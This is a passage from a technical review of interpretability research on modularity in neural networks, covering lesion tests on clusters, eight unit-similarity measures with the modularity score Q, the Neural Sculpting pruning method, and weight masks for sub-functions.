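| | Activations | 1.73 / 1.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 1.09 / 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
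| | Activations | 1.40 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 2.34 / 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| | Activations | 1.89 / 1.13 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 1.82 / 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 / 1.06 |
| | Activations | – | – | 1.87 / 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | – |
| | Activations | 1.30 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.98 | – |

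Clustering one layer at a time gave similar results. Across the four ways of clustering, the Fisher statistic for the accuracy drop was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases. But the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five of the 20, four of them from VGG-16.

The two numbers can disagree because a few very important clusters raise the Fisher statistic a lot, while unimportant ones hardly lower it. Suppose removing any random group lowers accuracy by about 1 point, removing one cluster lowers it by 1.8 points, and removing another lowers it by 0.2. The first cluster's drop is larger than those of all its controls and the second's is smaller, so the Fisher statistic is about 1.86, nearly twice the chance value. The effect measure is the average of 1.29 and 0.33, which is 0.81. Hod and colleagues count this pattern as a success, since the method has found some groups worth a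 closer look even if the typical group is unremarkable.

In this example, removing one of the two clusters causes a 1-point drop on average, the same as removing a random group, yet the clusters' average effect measure is below 1. This happens because low scores pull the average down more than high scores raise it, so even random groups would tend to average below 1. Values such as 0.93 or 0.98 are therefore not evidence that clusters matter less than random groups.

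A more serious concern is that the controls match the clusters only in size and layer. If a clustering algorithm happened to put units with large weights in one cluster and units with small weights in another, removing the first cluster would probably have more effect than removing its controls, and removing the second would have less. The Fisher statistic would rise even if the units in each cluster had nothing else in common. Further controls matched for weight magnitude would show how much of the result this explains.

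### Features in common, but not classes

The image score was significantly high in 15 of 20 cases, and the class range in only two. In VGG-16 the class range was much lower for clusters than for random groups, so removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes. The output entropy also rarely showed coherence by class.

This makes sense if the clusters detect features that many classes share. Hod and colleagues also trained networks on the two-digit sums and visualized the first-layer clusters with Watanabe's correlation method, including the sign alignment. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so much less. A cluster that responds to the left digit has a clear function but isn't specific to any one class. If the left digit is a 3, for example, the last digit of the sum can still be anything from 0 to 9. Removing the cluster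 should therefore damage all ten answers about equally, which would give it a low class range.

A high image score is better evidence of shared features for weight clusters than for activation clusters. The units in an activation cluster have activations that rise and fall together (or in opposition), so it is unsurprising that one image can drive them all. This may be why the CIFAR-10 network has an image-score statistic of 2.34 for activation clusters and 1.46 for weight clusters. The weight graph contains no information about images, so a high score is less expected for weight clusters.

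Hod and colleagues recommend their method for screening networks before a closer investigation. They acknowledge that it does not identify the function of a cluster or the relations between clusters.

### What lesions miss

Redundancy can make a lesion test either understate or overstate a cluster's importance. Removing a cluster, like removing a single unit, can have little effect even if the network normally uses it, because a backup remains. This may happen when two units that carry the same signal are in different clusters.

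If two copies of a neuron are in the same cluster, the error goes in the opposite direction. Removing a cluster of 64 units from a layer of 256 removes both copies, while a random group of 64 contains both only about 6 per cent of the time. The cluster then looks far more important than its controls just because it contains duplicates. Hod and colleagues accept that redundancy may contribute to their results but doubt that it explains them fully. Activation clusters should collect more duplicates than weight clusters, but they were not reliably more important or coherent.

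Removing units in pairs can reveal units that back each other up. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial system with known critical units, redundant pairs and pairs that work only in combination. A model learned from the effects of some removals to predict the effects of others. Its average error was 0.034 when it learned from 4 pairwise removals and 0.015 when it learned from 56. It recovered the redundant pairs well, but could not reliably find the pairs that work in combination. The number of pairs to test also grows quickly, from 120 for 16 clusters to 32,640 for 256 single units. Finding three-way backups would take even more removals.

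A lesion can also do damage without removing any information. If a unit has an activation of 5 on every image, it carries no information about the image, but later units were trained with that constant input. Setting the unit to zero shifts their sums and may cause errors. Setting it to its average activation would do no harm, so that kind of lesion is a useful second test.

Even a large, genuine drop in accuracy does not show which function the network has lost. A double dissociation, of the kind that Saha and colleagues later looked for in subspaces, would be more informative.

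### Training a network to have modules

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, examined how separate the clusters in ordinary networks are. They measured the share of squared weight that lies within clusters. In the four-unit example this share is (16 + 16)/34, or 94 per cent. With k equal clusters and no structure, it would be 1/k. When spectral clustering split a layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier into two clusters, the share was about 60 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. In the small language model Pythia-70m, it was also 60 per cent with two clusters, but with four it was 24 per cent, slightly below the chance level of 25. Studying one of these clusters in isolation would therefore leave out a large part of its input.

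This does not contradict the shuffle tests, which compare a network's clusterability with chance. A network can be more clusterable than every shuffled version of it and still have thoroughly entangled clusters.

Golechha and colleagues then divided a layer's units into four equal blocks, in numerical order, and added a training reward for keeping weights inside the blocks. Running spectral clustering first brought no lasting benefit. In Pythia-70m, the share of weight inside the blocks rose from 24 to 97 per cent after two passes through the training data.

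The blocks did not become more specialised. Golechha and colleagues switched off one block at a time to test whether the network needs it, and switched off all the others to test whether it is enough by itself. In the CIFAR-10 network, some blocks were both necessary and sufficient for a class, such as trucks, but blocks in an ordinarily trained network also specialised in classes. In Google's language model Gemma, blocks did not specialise in particular kinds of chemistry question with either form of training.

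For CIFAR-10, the circuits in the ordinary network, meaning the sets of connections it needs to recognise each class, had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the network with separate blocks. The missing connections between blocks cannot explain this directly, since they make up less than 0.4 per cent of the network. The smaller circuits may make a network with separate blocks easier to analyse, even if no block has a function of its own.

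Filan and colleagues had already shown that a low n-cut need not reflect the task. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and those between units with different tags by 0.6. They then trained the network as usual. In pruned MNIST networks, the n-cut fell from 8.9 to 5.8 with no loss of accuracy. Those networks would easily pass any shuffle test, even though the outlines of their clusters were set at random before training. Training may still have given the clusters functions afterwards. The same method lowered the n-cut much less in convolutional networks.

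Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that rewarding separate weights is the wrong approach and lowers accuracy. They instead make blocks of units compete, so that only the block with the strongest activations stays on for each image. Training rewards a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the blocks over many images, and neither reward uses class information. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same block about three times as often as chance would predict.

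When Rossigneux and Haroun used more blocks, the categories became finer, which they describe as a hierarchical refinement. But they trained a separate network for each number of blocks, so the broad and narrow groups come from different networks.

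## Eight measures of similarity applied to the same networks

Before researchers can test a cluster by removing it, they have to decide what makes two units similar enough to belong to the same cluster. To test how much the clusters depend on this decision, Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 digit classifiers, measured the similarity of the units in each hidden layer in eight ways, and checked whether the eight sets of clusters matched.

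### What drives a unit and what the unit affects

The eight measures consist of four basic ones and a rescaled version of each. Two of the basic measures are upstream, which means that they compare what drives the units. The simpler one is covariance, which is large when two units' activations rise and fall together:

S = |Σ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two units, h̄ᵢ and h̄ⱼ are their averages, and the sum runs over K images. The other upstream measure, input sensitivity, compares how the two activations respond to a small change in each pixel x, summed over all pixels and images:

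S = |Σ (∂hᵢ/∂x)(∂hⱼ/∂x)| / K

Comparing units by their activations and by their input sensitivity can give different results. If one unit depends only on a single pixel and another only on the pixel next to it, their activations will usually rise and fall together, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. But no pixel affects both units, so their similarity in input sensitivity is zero.

The downstream measures compare what the units affect. Output sensitivity has the same form as input sensitivity, with the network's ten outputs y in place of the pixels:

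S = |Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ)| / K

The last measure uses the loss L, the error score that training reduces. Its second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian, show how far a change in one unit alters the other unit's effect on the loss:

S = |Σ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Suppose units 1 and 2 both respond to a closed loop at the top of the image, but unit 1 raises the "9" output and unit 2 raises the "8" output. If each unit's activation changes at rates of 2 and 1 with respect to two pixels, their input sensitivity is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Their effects on the "8" and "9" outputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their output sensitivity is 0. The units are therefore similar in how they respond to the input but not in how they affect the output. The reverse would be true of unit 1 and a unit that responds to a straight stem and raises "9".

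Units 1 and 2 can still be similar by the Hessian measure. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the size of the "8" output affects the loss only relative to the other outputs, including "9". If the network gives an image a 50 per cent chance of being an 8 and a 50 per cent chance of being a 9, the rescaled Hessian measure for the two units is 1, its maximum. The second derivatives are close to zero on images that the network classifies with confidence, so the measure depends mostly on the uncertain ones.

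Rescaling divides the similarity of two units by the square root of the product of their similarities to themselves:

Ŝᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(Sᵢᵢ × Sⱼⱼ)

This rescaling turns covariance into the absolute value of the correlation. It is useful because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In these networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the outputs nor the rescaled measures, but it doubles the unit's covariance with every other unit and halves its output sensitivity.

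### The modularity score

Lange and colleagues then looked for the partition of each layer with the highest modularity score, Q:

Q = Σ (e − a²)

The sum runs over the clusters. For each cluster, e is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between its members, excluding each unit's similarity to itself. The term a is the cluster members' share of that total when half of each pair's similarity is assigned to each of its two units. The null term, a², is the share that would fall inside the cluster if similarity were distributed among pairs at random, in proportion to each unit's total.

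Suppose units A and B have a similarity of 0.8, as do C and D, and every other pair has 0.1. The six similarities add up to 2, and each unit has a quarter of the total.

| Clusters | Share within clusters | Null term | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Four single units | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| One cluster of four | 1 | 1 | 0 |

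An undivided layer always has a Q of 0, so the highest Q is never negative. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) add in *Modularity and random graphs* that it is always below 1. Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that a search for the highest Q can leave a network whole, with a Q of 0, when no division is any good. Agglomerative clustering cannot do this.

A positive Q is still weak evidence of modules. In a ring of 12 units, each with a similarity of 1 to its two neighbours and 0 to the rest, no point is a better boundary than any other. Yet cutting the ring into three arcs of four units gives a Q of 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42, well above the 0.3 for the two obvious pairs in the table. The null term corrects for each unit's total similarity, but not for searching many partitions and keeping the best. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*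 shows that graphs with random links also reach high values of Q.

It is also unclear whether the null term suits this kind of data. It comes from work on networks whose links are either present or absent, and Lange and colleagues concede that it may not apply to similarities between units. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) argues that ordinary modularity gives systematically biased clusters when the links are correlations. Comparing a trained network's Q with that of untrained networks is a sensible precaution, since both scores come from the same formula and search.

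Finding the best partition exactly is impractical, so Lange and colleagues approximated it in two steps. First, they subtracted the null value from the similarity for each pair of units and took the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. Units with positive entries went into one cluster and units with negative entries into the other. In the four-unit example, the eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates A and B from C and D. They repeated this procedure within each cluster and kept only the splits that raised Q. Second, they picked units at random and reassigned each one, usually but not always to the cluster that gave the highest Q. Accepting an occasional drop in Q helps the search escape a partition that no single move can improve. The two steps together found partitions that scored at least as high as those from either step alone.

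### Four predictions that failed

The main experiment used networks with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and two hidden layers of 64 units. Lange and colleagues trained 270 of them, nine for each of 30 settings of regularisation, which is used to reduce overfitting. Nine settings varied an L2 penalty on the squares of the weights, seven varied an L1 penalty on their absolute values, and 14 varied the dropout rate. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80 per cent, which left 249, and calculated all similarities on images not used for training. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks.

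The published version used 100 untrained networks of each architecture instead. It also added 45 networks with two layers of 256 units and 45 with five layers of 64, before any exclusions.

Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions before running the experiments, and all four turned out to be at least partly wrong.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q, because it spreads each function over many units. | Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did. |
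| The L2 penalty hardly affects Q. | It raised Q. |
| The L1 penalty raises Q by thinning out the connections between subnetworks. | The effect was surprisingly weak. In the wider networks there were signs of it on the downstream measures, until the penalty grew large enough to harm accuracy. |
| All eight measures give much the same picture. | Upstream and downstream measures gave different trends and different clusters. |

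### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised Q most clearly on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The number of clusters changed little, so the clusters must have become more sharply separated. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units within each cluster behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can fill in when dropout switches another off during training. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' weight graphs more clusterable.

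If they are right, a layer can have a higher Q with less division of labour. For example, a layer with 16 copies of each of four detectors has a high Q, while a layer of 64 units that detect 64 different things has a low Q if no two units are much alike. Duplicates can also make a cluster seem more important in a lesion test than it is, so the same redundancy may produce both a high Q and a damaging lesion.

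However, the argument for near-copies is indirect. In the four-unit example, raising the similarity within the pairs from 0.8 to 1 increases Q from 0.30 to 0.33, but lowering the similarity between the pairs from 0.1 to 0.05 instead increases it to 0.39. The sharper separation could therefore come from clusters becoming less similar to each other, without their members becoming near-copies. A direct test would be to remove one unit from a cluster and see whether the others make up for it.

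Later work partly supports the redundancy account. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half, and suggests that storing each feature in several units leaves room for fewer features. Larger networks were less sensitive, and Lange and colleagues likewise found a much weaker effect of dropout in their wider networks. But *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that dropout had almost no effect on how well a random subset of a layer's units can stand in for the whole layer. This result concerns redundancy across the whole layer, not copies within a cluster, but it still makes it risky to assume that every network trained with dropout contains many duplicates.

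### Whether the measures find the same clusters

Lange and colleagues compared two partitions of the same layer using element similarity, which *On comparing clusterings* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2017) defines unit by unit. When each unit belongs to exactly one cluster, the formula for a unit simplifies to the number of units that its clusters in the two partitions share (including the unit itself), divided by the size of the larger cluster. The score is the average over all units.

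Identical partitions score 1, but unrelated partitions still score above 0. If two unrelated partitions each divide 64 units into four clusters of 16, the two clusters containing a given unit share about 4.6 units on average. The score is then about 0.29, so a low positive score can mean that the partitions are unrelated.

A score can also be low because a layer has several equally good partitions, as the ring does. Moving all three boundaries along by two units leaves Q at 0.42, but the old and new partitions have an element similarity of only 0.5. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports something similar in a real network. Ten searches over a graph of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, gave similar values of Q but not always the same groups. To check for this problem, Lange and colleagues added a transfer test, in which they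 took the clusters from one measure and calculated their Q on the similarities from another. If the partitions differed only because several were equally good, Q would stay high.

Both tests gave broadly the same results. Clusters from different upstream measures usually agreed well, as did clusters from different downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Rescaling changed the clusters only a little, and switching between the two basic measures in a family changed them moderately. The split between upstream and downstream measures also appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

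Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, as expected from the formulas. In networks of this kind, the Hessian measure combines the same rates of change as output sensitivity, weighted by the probabilities that the network assigns to the digits. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of roughly 10 per cent, so the rescaled Hessian measure for units 1 and 2 is about 0.11, close to their output sensitivity of 0. Because the two measures nearly coincide before training, their agreement is not evidence that training has produced modules.

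The upstream measures agreed with one another only in trained networks. Their agreement was low in lightly regularised networks and became strong as regularisation increased. Near-copies could account for some of this agreement, because two units with the same incoming weights and bias are similar on every upstream measure. Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream clusters, but it remained low.

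Getting the same groups from correlation and covariance is therefore weak evidence that the groups are functional. Agreement between an upstream and a downstream measure would be much stronger evidence, but it rarely occurred in these networks. The number of clusters is also uninformative. It was usually between two and six in the 64-unit layers, and training barely changed it. Lange and colleagues attribute this number to the MNIST images, but they used only one dataset, so it could equally come from the size of the layers or from Q itself.

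### Upstream and downstream in language models

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, and that upstream and downstream similarity may align better in larger models with more structured tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the eight-way comparison in a large language model, though researchers have compared what drives a single feature with what that feature affects.

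Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each feature, they used the model's weights to list the 20 words or word pieces that the feature should promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour words on the list.

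Few of the 6,800 sampled features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Another, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

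This resembles the mismatch in the digit classifiers but doesn't replicate it. A feature with an input score of 0 still responds to something in the text, but not to the words it promotes. Some of the mismatch here also reflects the difference between early and late layers, whereas Lange and colleagues compared clusters within a single layer.

A feature's downstream effect may vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from the smaller Gemma model in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features had a consistent effect, and the effects varied especially widely for features involved in tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, where the right answer differs each time. A method that described each feature by its average effect would miss what two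 copying features have in common. Output sensitivity could detect it, because it compares the effects of two units on each input before averaging.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to cluster neurons by their downstream effects at scale. The method estimates how strongly each neuron influences the model's next word on each prompt. It then links neurons that influence predictions on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This correction serves much the same purpose as the null term in Q. Finally, the method tests on new prompts whether each cluster is necessary and sufficient for the prediction. This is a stronger check than a high Q, but it is not fully independent, because the influence estimates used to build the clusters also roughly predict what removing a neuron would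 do. These clusters are therefore more likely to pass a lesion test than clusters built from activations alone.

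## Recovering a hierarchy that was built into the task

Nobody knows the right clusters for a network that classifies digits, so we can't tell from a disagreement between measures which is wrong. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis avoided this problem by building tasks from known parts, training networks on them, and checking whether their method, Neural Sculpting, found the same parts in the networks.

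### A task drawn as a graph

Most of the tasks are Boolean functions, which map on/off inputs to on/off outputs. Patil and colleagues draw each task as a function graph, with a node for every input, logic gate and output, and arrows showing which values feed which gates. The gates are AND, OR and one that passes its input on unchanged. An arrow can negate the value it carries.

Suppose the earlier example of four switches also has two lamps. Gate A is on if switches 1 and 2 are both on, and gate B is on if switches 3 and 4 are both on. Lamp 1 lights if A or B is on, and lamp 2 lights only if both are on.

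A sub-function is a set of closely connected nodes that together do one job, such as checking the first two switches. Two sub-functions are input-separable if they take their inputs from non-overlapping sets of nodes, as A and B do. A sub-function is reused if it has two or more outgoing arrows. A and B are both reused, since each feeds both lamps.

Reuse here means using one result in several places. A and B both perform AND, but on different switches, so Patil and colleagues do not count this as reuse. A network's connections are fixed, so it has to learn AND separately for each pair of switches.

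### What ordinary training leaves in the weights

Patil and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training keeps separate inputs apart. In their test task, inputs 1 and 2 determine outputs 1 and 2, while inputs 3 and 4 determine outputs 3 and 4. A fully connected network has paths from every input to every output, so they measured how strong those paths are:

π(i, j) = Σ |w₁| × |w₂| × …

The sum runs over all paths from input i to output j, and each term is the product of the absolute values of the weights along one path. If the weights reflect the task, the paths from input 1 to output 3 should be much weaker than those from input 1 to output 1.

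Networks with one hidden layer passed the test for both pairs of inputs, whether the layer had 24, 36 or 48 units. None of the networks with two or three hidden layers did. This may be partly because deeper networks have more paths from each input to each output, and differences between individual weights tend to average out over many paths. With 24 units per layer, an input reaches an output by 24 paths through one hidden layer but by 576 through two.

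This does not prove that the deeper networks mix the inputs. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, and output 1 weights them by 2 and −2, their effects on output 1 cancel exactly, but π still counts both paths from input 3 in full. Each comparison also involves only four path strengths on each side, so it could easily miss a real difference. The networks all learned the task perfectly, so in that sense they did keep the inputs apart. The test shows that this separation is hard to see in the weights, which is a problem for any method that clusters weights.

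Reused sub-functions were also hard to see. In another task, all signals pass through three gates and then two before reaching 16 outputs. A network with hidden layers of only three and two units can learn this task. But in wider networks, it took nearly all the units in both hidden layers to account for 90 per cent of the path strength to the outputs.

### Pruning units, then edges

Neural Sculpting therefore makes the network as small as possible before looking for modules. It starts by removing hidden units, which it ranks by loss sensitivity:

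S = |∂L/∂a × a|

Here a is the unit's activation and L is the loss. The score estimates how much the loss would change if a were set to zero.

The method removes the units with the lowest scores, retrains the network and repeats this as long as accuracy matches the original network's. When accuracy falls short, it goes back to the last successful version and halves the number of units to remove. It stops removing units when that number would fall below one. It then prunes edges the same way, ranking them by the absolute values of their weights.

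Pruning edges alone separated the inputs but did not recover both layers of reused gates. In most trials, the second hidden layer shrank to the two units the plan required, but the first did not shrink to three. Patil and colleagues suspect that early rounds of edge pruning remove some edges from every unit, leaving none with the dense connections those three gates need. Removing units before pruning edges solved this problem.

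They tried all combinations of 14 step sizes for units and five for edges on each network, 70 in all, and kept the result with the fewest connections.

### From a pruned network to modules

To group the units in a layer, the method lists the units in later layers that each one can still reach. It then applies agglomerative clustering with average linkage to these lists, where the distance between two lists is one minus their cosine similarity.

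Suppose pruning leaves the lamp network with one hidden unit, a, for gate A and another, b, for gate B. Switches 1 and 2 reach a and both lamps, so each has the list (1, 0, 1, 1), where the entries stand for a, b, lamp 1 and lamp 2. Switches 3 and 4 each have the list (0, 1, 1, 1). The distance between two switches is 0 if they are in the same pair and ⅓ if they are in different pairs.

The method sets the number of clusters using a version of the modularity score Q based on shares of the total distance instead of the total similarity, so lower scores are better. Dividing the switches into the two pairs gives 2 × (0 − 0.5²) = −0.5. Splitting one pair as well gives −0.375, so the method selects two clusters.

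This score is unreliable at the extremes. As with Q, a single cluster always scores 0. Putting every unit in its own cluster never scores above 0, even when the connections are random. The method therefore runs a further test if the best score is close to zero or belongs to the smallest or largest number of clusters tried. This test checks whether two groups reach fewer later units in common than chance would predict. Each pair of switches reaches three of the four later units, so chance predicts 3 × 3 / 4 = 2.25 units in common. The pairs actually have two in common, slightly fewer than predicted, so they stay separate. With this test, the method can find that a layer has no groups.

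Finally, the method joins clusters in neighbouring layers into modules. It joins two clusters if at least a certain share of the edges leaving the earlier one go to the later one, and at least the same share of the edges entering the later one come from the earlier one. For Boolean tasks, the threshold is 90 per cent.

In the lamp network, a and b reach the same two lamps. Their lists are therefore identical, and they form one cluster even though they respond to different switches. Only half the edges into this cluster come from switches 1 and 2, so the method doesn't join it to them. The result is two input modules feeding one output module, which contains both gates and both lamps. That is a reasonable summary of the task, but it doesn't show that A and B are separate sub-functions. Like the downstream measures of Lange and colleagues, the method groups units only by where their signals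 go.

### How often the method found the plan

Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials for each of four simple function graphs, using three widths, three depths and four random starts. They did the same for a task in which the network receives two MNIST digits side by side and classifies both. The counts for the Boolean tasks come from their conference slides.

| Task | Successful trials | Score threshold | Share of edges needed to join clusters |
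|---|---|---|---|
| Input-separable sub-functions | 36 of 36 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| One reused sub-function | 35 of 36 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sub-functions with both properties | 36 of 36 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| No separate sub-functions | 36 of 36 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Naming two digits | 33 of 36 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The fourth task works as a null model. All its nodes are closely connected, so the correct answer is a single module, and the method found it every time.

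The method's success depended on how clearly the task separated its sub-functions. The method found a sub-function more often when more outputs used it. When only one or two outputs use it, a network can compute each output more directly and gains little from computing the sub-function separately. When two sub-functions shared more inputs, the method found them less often and tended to put the early hidden units into one module. When they shared all their inputs, some networks had structures that Patil and colleagues could not match to any valid function graph.

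The two-digit task tests separation but not hierarchy, because its halves never need to interact. A harder task tested both. The network saw two digits from 0 to 7, each of which can be written as three bits, and had to compute three Boolean functions of those bits. The method usually found the three output modules. It found the two input modules only in deeper networks, and it rarely separated the middle-layer units, often putting them into one module.

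Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have been deep enough. The clustering rule could also be partly responsible. If two units carry information about different digits but feed the same output functions, their lists may be nearly identical, like those of a and b in the lamp network. In either case, the method worked worst where the simple functions feed into the complex ones, which is the part that makes the task hierarchical.

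### Settings chosen with the answer in view

Patil and colleagues tuned and tested the method on the same four simple graphs, so the near-perfect scores on these graphs show how well it can do when tuned to the right answer. The later graphs and the digit tasks are better evidence that it works on new problems.

The method's success depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. In one setting for the reused sub-function, with two hidden layers of 24 units, the method failed for all four random starts at a learning rate of 0.005 and succeeded for all four at 0.05. All eight networks had learned the task perfectly before pruning. Patil and colleagues explain that low learning rates tend to leave too many connections in place.

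Single, complete, average and Ward linkage all gave a success rate of 99 per cent when combined with the modularity score. Pruning probably leaves units in the same group with such similar lists that any linkage rule will join them. The score used to choose the number of clusters mattered more than the linkage rule. One other standard score also gave 99 per cent, but two others gave 49 per cent.

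The thresholds are harder to defend because they change between the Boolean and digit tasks. If 70 per cent of a cluster's outgoing edges go to one cluster in the next layer, and these make up 70 per cent of that cluster's incoming edges, the two form one module at a threshold of 0.6 but separate modules at 0.9. The threshold can therefore change the number of levels in the hierarchy. A researcher can check which threshold gives the right number when the hierarchy was built into the task, but not when the network is unfamiliar. In an unfamiliar network, a hierarchy that appears at only one threshold would deserve little trust.

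### Several correct hierarchies for one function

The hierarchy recovered also depends on the depth of the network. Patil and colleagues built a function graph with five levels, in which two input-separable sub-functions feed an intermediate one, which feeds two output sub-functions. The method could recover all three kinds of sub-function from networks with enough layers for all five levels. In shallower networks, it found the input sub-functions but merged the intermediate and output ones into a single module.

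Both answers can be correct, because the same Boolean function has different function graphs when fewer levels are available. But the researcher chooses the network's depth before training, so the number of levels in the result depends on that choice as well as on the task.

A network can also solve a task in an unplanned way at the same depth. In the lamp task, a hidden unit could check directly whether all four switches are on and send the answer to lamp 2. Units a and b would then feed only lamp 1. This network lights the lamps correctly, though it needs 11 connections instead of 8. A method that reported gates A and B as reused would describe it wrongly.

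In many of the trials that Patil and colleagues counted as failures, the method had recovered a different graph for the same function, with two, four or six extra edges. When each output sub-function was used only once, several valid graphs had equal numbers of nodes and edges. The method recovered different ones from networks of the same depth, so preferring the simplest graph would not identify a single correct answer. The reported success rates therefore do not separate failures of the method from correct descriptions of networks that had learned a different hierarchy from the intended one.

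Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that many descriptions can fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They tried every subnetwork and found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

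One argument for pruning is that a fully pruned network should contain far fewer subnetworks that work on their own. Having more outputs may also help. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of logic gates that networks learned at once from one to four, the number of valid descriptions fell. This fits the finding that Neural Sculpting works better when more outputs use a sub-function, since each additional use rules out some alternatives.

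### What pruning changes

Neural Sculpting is meant to reveal the structure of a task, so the pruned network doesn't have to match the original. The difference matters when the goal is to explain a network already in use, because the original network's weights failed the separation test and the pruned network passed only after many rounds of deletion and retraining.

Pruning can prove that an output does not depend on a particular switch. If no path remains from switch 3 to an output, switch 3 cannot affect that output. Clustering a dense network can only suggest this independence, because the connections are weak rather than absent.

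Partial pruning gives no such guarantee. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights in an image classifier and measured how far its n-cut was below that of shuffled copies. The gap grew from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 with 70 per cent removed and 1.03 with 90 per cent removed, so the weights became much more modular. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decisions about one class. In the original network, this set contained 15 per cent of the nodes on average. After pruning, the sets were slightly larger, and those for different classes overlapped at least as much.

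Zhang compared the pruned networks with an unpruned one that had received the same extra training, because retraining alone changed several of the other measures about as much as pruning did. The same control would be useful for Neural Sculpting, where a dense network retrained for as many rounds would show how much of the separation comes from deleting connections rather than from longer training.

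Pruning also removes redundancy. If a network computes gate A twice, the method deletes one copy as soon as the other is good enough. The pruned network shows what the task requires, but not the redundancy that makes lesions of ordinary networks so hard to interpret.

### Naming the sub-function first

A different approach starts with a function and looks for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, leave a trained network's weights unchanged and give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. On every training step, they keep or delete each weight at random according to its probability, then adjust the probabilities to improve performance on the chosen function. A penalty lowers the probabilities of weights that aren't needed for the function. At the end, the weights with probabilities above one half form the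 mask for that function. The mask can only keep or delete a weight, because scaling weights might create a function that the network never learned.

They argue that clustering units can miss functional modules because a unit may do little more than carry signals for several functions that use different weights. Their results for image classifiers support this. When they removed the weights that only one CIFAR-10 class needed, accuracy on that class dropped sharply and accuracy on the others barely changed. When Hod and colleagues removed clusters of units, the effects were rarely so specific.

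In their clearest test with structure built into the task, a network learns to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two additions use separate inputs and outputs. For each addition, they found a mask that selects the weights it uses in a feedforward network, then removed those weights.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
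|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This double dissociation shows that the network had learned addition twice. Someone who designed the task around one adder for both pairs would expect a single shared module, but an accurate method would not find one. The two additions shared few weights even in a recurrent network, which could have processed the pairs one after the other with the same weights. In another experiment, addition and multiplication had the same inputs and outputs, and their masks overlapped most in the input and output layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations.

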